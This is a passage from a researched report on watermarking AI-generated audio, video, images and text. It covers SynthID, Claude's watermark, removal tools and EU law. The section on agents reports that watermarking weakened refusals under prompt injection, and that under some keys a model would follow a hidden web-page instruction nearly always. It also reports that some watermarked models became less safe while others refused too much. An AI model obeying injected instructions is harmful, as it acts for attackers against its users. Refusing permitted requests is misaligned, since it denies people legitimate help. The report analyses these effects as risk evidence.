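| Training on codec and other distortions | 3.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Detector that favours the most useful moments | 3.58 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Mark removed where it harms PESQ most | 4.09 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Error-correcting code | 4.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

*AudioNoisePrints* (2026) describes a fundamental trade-off for marks added after generation, in which more audible changes make a mark harder to erase. The second row of the table fits this, since codec training lowered PESQ by almost a full point. The later rows recover that loss and keep most of the robustness, so Timbre had been getting less robustness than it could for the amount of audible change it made.

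On the full test set of 2,620 recordings, the finished mark scored 0.83 after TiCodec, meaning the detector caught about 71% of marked clips. None of the five earlier marks scored above 0.25 after any of the three codecs, which corresponds to catching about 15% of clips. However, the finished mark carries only ten bits, so even a detector that required all ten to match would accept about 1 unmarked recording in 1,000 by chance. That is far more than 3 in 100,000, so a provider would need a longer message.

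Protection learned from one codec carries over unevenly to others. In O'Reilly and colleagues' test, the Collaborative mark, which its designers had trained against DAC, reached 69% on DAC and 41% to 44% on FACodec and TiCodec, two codecs that nearly erased the other four marks. It reached only 26% on EnCodec and did worse than the other marks on MP3. The mark by Brulec and colleagues transferred well to DAC but hardly at all to TiCodec. A provider can't assume that a mark will survive a codec released after the mark was trained.

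### Do real codecs behave like ideal ones?

In theory, a codec that keeps only what people perceive would discard an imperceptible mark. Results at low bit rates are consistent with this. FACodec uses a fifth as many bits as EnCodec, and the speech scored 4.79 with both. After FACodec, the detectors for Timbre, WavMark, AudioSeal and MaskMark caught between 0% and 3% of marked clips, about what chance would give at a 1% false positive rate. O'Reilly and colleagues explain that such codecs discard fine detail and generate a plausible replacement.

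An ideal codec would discard any detail that listeners don't need, and higher-bitrate codecs are further from that ideal. AudioSeal's detector found the watermark in every clip after EnCodec and DAC compression. The watermark is hard to hear, so those codecs must preserve some of that detail. Özer and colleagues expect codecs to preserve less of it as they improve, and they note that the codec is usually applied last, after the watermark.

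Chernin and Fetaya's mark survives even TiCodec at 3 kilobits per second while scoring about 4.0 on PESQ, but this may not be a counterexample to the trade-off between quality and robustness. Their signal-to-noise ratios imply that the mark has about nine times the energy of Timbre's. They also removed it from the parts of the spectrogram that affect PESQ most, so PESQ may overstate the quality. An intelligibility score fell from 0.993 to 0.966, and they used only automatic scores. The mark may survive because it is audible, since codecs are designed to preserve what listeners can hear. If it is inaudible, it survives because today's codecs still encode inaudible detail, and a better codec could remove it.

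A watermark in the pitch, pronunciation or timing of generated speech would be more likely to survive a codec, because a codec has to preserve those features. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that existing watermarks, including several built into speech generators, don't alter them.

### Combining evidence across video frames

Video gives a detector many frames to examine. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo et al., 2025) tested four marks on 1,350 clips from three generators, with 14 to 150 frames per clip. StegaStamp is an image mark applied to every frame. VideoSeal marks selected frames and copies the change to their neighbours, REVMark works on groups of eight frames, and VideoShield marks the generator's starting noise.

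VideoShield did terribly when quality was measured by comparing each marked clip with its unmarked version. Its error at a typical pixel was about 40% of the full brightness range, roughly the difference between two unrelated videos. As with images marked in the starting noise, this comparison is a poor measure of how good the result looks. *VideoMark* (2025) instead used a set of automatic quality scores called VBench, and VideoShield's average score was within 0.04 of the best mark's for video generated from an image.

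In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the detectors caught nearly every unaltered clip, and swapping, dropping or averaging frames made little difference. Compression did more damage. REVMark and StegaStamp were vulnerable to JPEG and MPEG-4 compression even when the video still looked good, and heavier MPEG-4 compression raised the miss rate for all four watermarks. Cartoons lost their watermarks more easily than realistic scenes, probably because flat areas have little texture to hide them. Only VideoSeal withstood cropping. *Video Seal* (2024), its developers' paper, reports that 80% of the bits were correct after a severe crop. For a 96-bit message, that is as strong evidence of a watermark as reading 32 bits perfectly.

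Image watermarks don't always survive temporal edits to video as well as StegaStamp did. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) reports that the bit accuracy of older image watermarks fell to between 50% and 70% when frames were averaged or shifted in time. It proposes spreading the message redundantly across space and time.

The miss rate also depends on how the detector combines frames. Suppose each frame gives the right value for a bit 65% of the time, the message has 32 bits and the detector requires 27 to match. Averaging the frames' accuracies gives 65% however long the clip is, so the detector misses the watermark. A majority vote across frames on each bit gets about 89% of the bits right with 15 frames, just enough to pass, and over 99% with 61. These figures assume that frames fail independently. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the real gain is smaller.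 Jiang and colleagues still found that averaging accuracies gave the highest miss rates, and that combining the detector's raw scores for each bit before rounding them did better.

Flagging a video whenever enough individual frames passed the test gave the lowest miss rates. For StegaStamp, Jiang and colleagues' rule requires only two frames, even in a 150-frame clip. An editor would have to spoil almost every frame to remove the mark, but a forger with full access to the detector needs to fake only two. The rule also assumes that unmarked frames trigger false alarms independently. If similar frames trigger them together, the false positive rate for 150 frames could be as high as about 0.42% instead of the intended 0.01%. Jiang and colleagues saw no false positives in 1,000 real videos, which rules out rates above about 0.3% for similar videos.

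Their benchmark includes no neural codec and no regeneration, so there is much less evidence for video than for speech. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues suggests that watermarks in longer videos should be easier to detect. If regeneration adds enough noise to limit detection to 9.2% in a single frame, and does so independently in each of 150 frames, the combined marks are about 12 standard deviations above the noise. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the attack will work. However, a model that regenerates the whole clip from a compressed representation could merge the repeated marks and remove most of the detector's advantage.

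## Evidence from deployed watermarks

Researchers mostly benchmark watermarks they can download and run themselves. Most people encounter watermarks in commercial products, and most of the evidence about these watermarks comes from the companies that operate them. Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023 and has marked text in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Anthropic began marking text from its Claude models in August 2026, using a version of Google's method.

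### How SynthID-Text picks a word

SynthID-Text is a form of keyed sampling, which changes only how the generator draws each token. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the draw as a knockout tournament:

- A hash of the secret key and the four preceding tokens produces a seed. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a row of random digits, each 0 or 1, with one digit per round.
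- The generator draws the entrants from the model's ordinary distribution. A three-round tournament has eight entrants, and a likely token may enter several times.
- The entrants meet in pairs. In the first round, the token with the higher first digit wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The second round uses the second digit, and so on until one token remains.

The usual setting is 30 rounds. That would require over a billion entrants, so in practice the software computes the effect of each round on the probabilities directly. If a token has probability p(x) before a round and digit g(x) in that round, its probability afterwards is

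p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G)

where G is the total probability of all tokens whose digit is 1. Suppose "gray" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, and "gray" has a 1 while "overcast" has a 0. Then "gray" rises to 75%. After 30 rounds, one of the two words usually has almost all the probability. Over random keys, g(x) and G both average one half, so each word's average probability stays at p(x) and the mark is distortion-free.

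The detector recomputes the digits of every token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5. For marked text, the winner's first digit averages

1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

where Σp² is the chance that two draws from the model give the same token. An even choice between two words gives 0.625, and a choice in which "Berlin" has 99.9% gives 0.5005. Later rounds contribute less because the earlier ones have already narrowed the choice. In the weather example, the second round's average is about 0.609.

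If the same four tokens recur within a response, the watermark's digits recur too, and the text can fall into loops. The generator therefore turns the watermark off wherever a context repeats within the response. It could also store contexts from earlier responses, which would preserve variety between responses but make the watermark harder to detect and take more computation. Dathathri and colleagues chose to track contexts only within each response, and they acknowledge that different responses to the same prompt become somewhat more alike.

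*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, describes a test that outsiders can run by sending thousands of similar prompts to a model and looking for a green-list pattern in the answers. The test consistently detected the watermark on a local model with SynthID-Text. It found no reliable evidence of one in the Gemini 1.5 API, which fits Google's statement that it watermarked text only in the Gemini app and website.

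### What Google's quality tests can rule out

Google DeepMind (2024) claimed that its text watermark, introduced in May 2024, caused no loss of quality, accuracy, creativity or speed. It published the evidence in Nature that October. The speed claim is nearly right, since the watermark slowed a small open model by 0.57%.

The main evidence on quality is a live experiment. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over nearly 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

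The article doesn't make clear how many of the 20 million responses had a rating, which determines how small a loss in quality the comparison could have detected. Assuming 70% of ratings are positive, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.04 percentage points if all the responses were rated and about 0.4 points if only one in a hundred was. Even the wider margin excludes any general decline that users would care about.

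Thumbs-up rates don't rule out rare harm. A watermark that ruined one answer in a thousand would lower the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Users also can't penalize an error they don't notice, or a loss of variety that shows only across repeated answers.

In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, an open Google model, to 3,000 questions that call for a simple explanation. Their ratings did not differ significantly in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. If each question got one rating and there were no ties, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, so the study would probably have missed a true 51-to-49 preference for the unmarked answers.

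These results are expected mathematically, because a watermark that is distortion-free for a single response does not change the average score of such responses over random keys, however quality is measured. The experiments are useful mainly for checking the software and the particular key that Google used.

Google has published much less about detection in Gemini than about output quality. Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on Gemma and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, at a false positive rate of 1%. They note that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy in their next-word predictions, which makes the watermark harder to detect. Detection rates may therefore be lower in Gemini than in these small models.

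### Google's image mark

SynthID for images is a pixel mark that one neural network adds to the finished picture and another detects. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. They chose a pixel mark over one in the starting noise partly because a single detector can then serve every Google image model, present and future. However, the pixel mark always changes the picture.

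The watermark uses two networks trained to minimise detection errors, averaged over ordinary edits, while keeping the visible difference between the marked and unmarked picture below a limit. Raising the limit makes the mark more robust. Adding a message, called the payload, makes the problem harder, so quality, robustness and payload trade off against one another.

Gowal and colleagues found automatic quality scores unreliable, so they relied on people instead. During development, team members saw marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate within 10 points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A viewer who scores 60% recognises the mark in about one pair in five and guesses the rest, though these viewers had the advantage of knowing what to look for and being able to zoom in.

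Outside raters looked for flaws in one picture at a time. The study collected 10,000 ratings per watermark, half of them for unmarked pictures. If raters find flaws in 20% of unmarked pictures, the margin of error on the difference between marked and unmarked pictures is about 1.6 percentage points, so a watermark could add visible flaws to 1% of pictures without producing a statistically significant difference.

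The robustness test applied 30 kinds of everyday edit to 10,000 photographs and set each detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the strongest version of every edit. The table gives the share of watermarked pictures each detector caught. Where the source gives a narrow range, the table shows the midpoint. WAM and Video Seal are both from Meta.

| Mark | All edits, random strength | All edits, full strength | Geometric edits, full strength | Combined edits, full strength |
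|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 98.1% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 15.6% | 27.5% |

SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, and StegaStamp added the most. An invisible pixel mark can evidently survive rotation and cropping, which defeated several older marks in earlier benchmarks.

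SynthID-O carries 136 bits. After the strongest combined edits, its detector read 89.5% of them correctly. At that error rate, an ideal error-correcting code could still deliver about 70 bits, and identifying one user in a million takes only 20.

SynthID-O is the version that Google offers to partners, and Gowal and colleagues give no detection rates for the system in Google's own products. They tested quality on generated pictures 1,536 pixels wide but robustness on photographs 512 pixels wide, so the two sets of results don't describe the same images.

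The largest omission is regeneration. Google's researchers say they trained the mark to withstand weak regeneration models, but the 30 edits include none, and they report no detection rate after one. They call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale for people without access to the networks. Publishing the weak points would help those people, which is a fair reason to withhold them, but outsiders therefore can't compare Google's mark with the theorem by Zhao and colleagues on regeneration.

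### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains that the watermark determines low-stakes choices between words and adds no hidden characters. Anthropic reports that internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it published no sample sizes or scores. For outside evidence, Anthropic cites Google's two studies.

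The signal is weak in short and factual passages, which leave little free choice of words, and in code, where most of the freedom is in places such as comments. When Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's draft, the watermark can appear only in the corrected words, which may be too few for detection. A translation by Claude does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. Anthropic adds that whether the text is still AI-generated at that point is arguable. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by a second model without a watermark is as AI-generated as the original and carries no mark.

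Anthropic promised a detection service in August and by early December 2026 was offering it as a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own output. It planned to widen access over time. Anyone can already use its free checker for the signed metadata in files.

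Anthropic has not published a false positive rate or miss rate for its text detector. Independent researchers with access could measure both, starting with the weak cases Anthropic names. The watermark may also be unreliable in six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, if a developer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice.

Because the detector is in restricted preview, most people who want to remove the mark can't check whether they have succeeded. Anthropic describes this restriction as consistent with its commitments under the EU Code, so the duty to offer detection may not require a detector that everyone can query.

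### Watermarks in models that act

When a model works as an agent, the sampler that picks the tokens in its text also picks those in its tool calls, the commands it sends to other software. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published in September 2026, describes tests of six models with the distortion-free version of SynthID-Text. The watermark changed how often the models made correct tool calls and weakened refusals under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The effects depended on the model and the key, and on some models watermarking changed behaviour more than a change in temperature, the setting for randomness, did.

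Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if customers think watermarks make agents riskier. Its results still deserve attention because the mechanism is plausible.

Lasso reports the net change in performance and the share of tasks on which marked and unmarked runs disagree. Disagreement is hard to interpret by itself. If a model calls the right tool 90% of the time, two unmarked runs with different random numbers will disagree on 18% of tasks, with one succeeding and the other failing, although neither run is better. The most useful baseline is therefore a second unmarked run.

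A distortion-free watermark can still cause a net change under one key. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and its first word determines whether it refuses. Averaged over keys, the watermarked model also refuses 95% of the time. But after 30 rounds of the tournament, a given key leaves almost all the probability on one first word. The model therefore nearly always refuses that request under about 95% of keys and nearly always complies under about 5%.

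When thousands of agents each read a web page containing a hidden instruction once, the unmarked model would follow the instruction in about 5% of cases, while a watermarked model might follow it in nearly all of them or nearly none. This difference matters little against an attacker who can keep asking, since the unmarked model would also comply after about 20 attempts on average.

The risk could extend across requests because many chat systems put the same formatting tokens just before every reply. If those tokens fill the four-token window, the first word of every reply depends on the same digits, and an unlucky key would make compliance more likely in many conversations at once. A provider could guard against this by testing several keys for safety before choosing one, or by leaving the first few words of each reply unmarked. Neither Google nor Anthropic has said whether it does so.

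Independent work by Verma (2025), *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, points in a similar direction. In tests of two watermarking schemes on several models, some models became more helpful but less safe, and others refused too much. These shifts persisted after Verma controlled for perplexity, so worse text did not fully explain them. Generating two to four marked answers and having a separate reward model choose the best largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness without weakening detection. However, this multiplies the compute needed for generation and only works if the answers differ, which a fixed key makes less likely.

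Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear loss on maths and science problems with watermarks that are distortion-free on average. A watermark can have a small average effect and still have a large effect on particular prompts.

Outsiders can't easily test whether watermarking affects the quality of Claude's answers. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a note from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, points out that users can't turn the watermark off, so only Anthropic can run the same model with and without it. Researchers who saved answers from older Claude models before Anthropic began marking them could make a partial comparison.

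A text watermark also provides little evidence of what an agent did. Someone investigating a deleted file or a completed purchase, for example, has no text to test. *AgentMark* (2026) distinguishes the content an agent produces from its decisions, such as which tool to use next, and argues that provenance has to cover both.

### Tools that claim to remove the mark

Removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026), dated 13 August, describes one open-source project with more than 4,500 stars, a kind of bookmark, on GitHub. Six days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported over 14,000 in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*.

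Stars measure interest in the removal tools, but nobody had shown that the tools worked, and their makers had no access to Anthropic's detector. According to SC Media, many of the tools only strip metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark uses neither, so those tools would not remove it. Removing it requires extensive rewriting, and the developer of the popular project admitted that its rewriting function did not yet work.

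凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports that by 19 August the same developer was describing a tool that also rewords the text, though without a guarantee of removal. The developer supports labelling AI content but objects that a watermark treats authorship as all or nothing, since light editing by a model might also leave a mark. The article adds that if a removal tool uses AI to rewrite a text, EU law may require its provider to mark the new text.

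Controlled tests are a better guide than the advertising or the lack of proof. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, paraphrasing 40% of the wording halved SynthID-Text's detection rate. A tool that uses an unmarked model to thoroughly reword a text will therefore probably remove Claude's mark in many cases. Its users won't know when it has worked, and they will have a text that another model wrote.

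### What EU law asks

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may consider the limitations of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art when judging feasibility. The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied.

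The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. In early December, Anthropic's list of marked models went back to Claude Opus 3, released in 2024.

According to a European Commission press release (2026), signatories can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approve it as adequate. The Commission also promised guidelines on the scope of the duties and on matters the Code leaves out.

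Article 50(2) doesn't mention output quality, but the Code addresses it by calling for watermarks that people can't perceive. The Code also lists changes that a mark should withstand, from recompression to paraphrase.

### How the evidence compares with the legal wording

The published evidence on quality is good. Google's live experiment rules out any broad loss of quality in chatbot answers, and its image study rules out frequent visible flaws in the version of the watermark for partners. Nothing comparable covers agents, which made up a much smaller share of model use when Google ran its tests.

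Robustness depends on the type of content. If Google's own products do as well as SynthID-O, detection rates above 98% after everyday image edits would satisfy most readings of the law. For text, the Code lists paraphrase, and Anthropic says that heavy editing, paraphrase and translation may leave Claude's text with no detectable mark.

A provider can argue that the law requires only what is feasible, and the removal theorem supports that argument when the attacker is determined. But the theorem doesn't show that current text watermarks are as robust as they could be. In tests on small models, sentence-level watermarks such as PMark survived paraphrasing better, though they require several drafts of each sentence. Since feasibility under the law depends on cost as well as the state of the art, regulators will have to decide whether surviving a paraphrase justifies several times the computation.

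Text watermarks are weakest on interoperability. Anthropic explains that its key can't show whether a different AI wrote a text, even if that AI has its own watermark. A newspaper checking an anonymous document would have to ask every provider in turn. Signed metadata does better because any compatible program can read it, but free-form text rarely carries any.

Reliability is the hardest requirement to judge because it depends on error rates that providers haven't published. Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays that students wrote without AI. A detector set to the 1% false positive rate common in research would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, while one set to 3 in 100,000 would flag about three. The second setting would also miss more watermarked essays, especially short ones. Anthropic has opened its detector preview to educational organisations, but its public documents don't specify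 which kind of detector they get.
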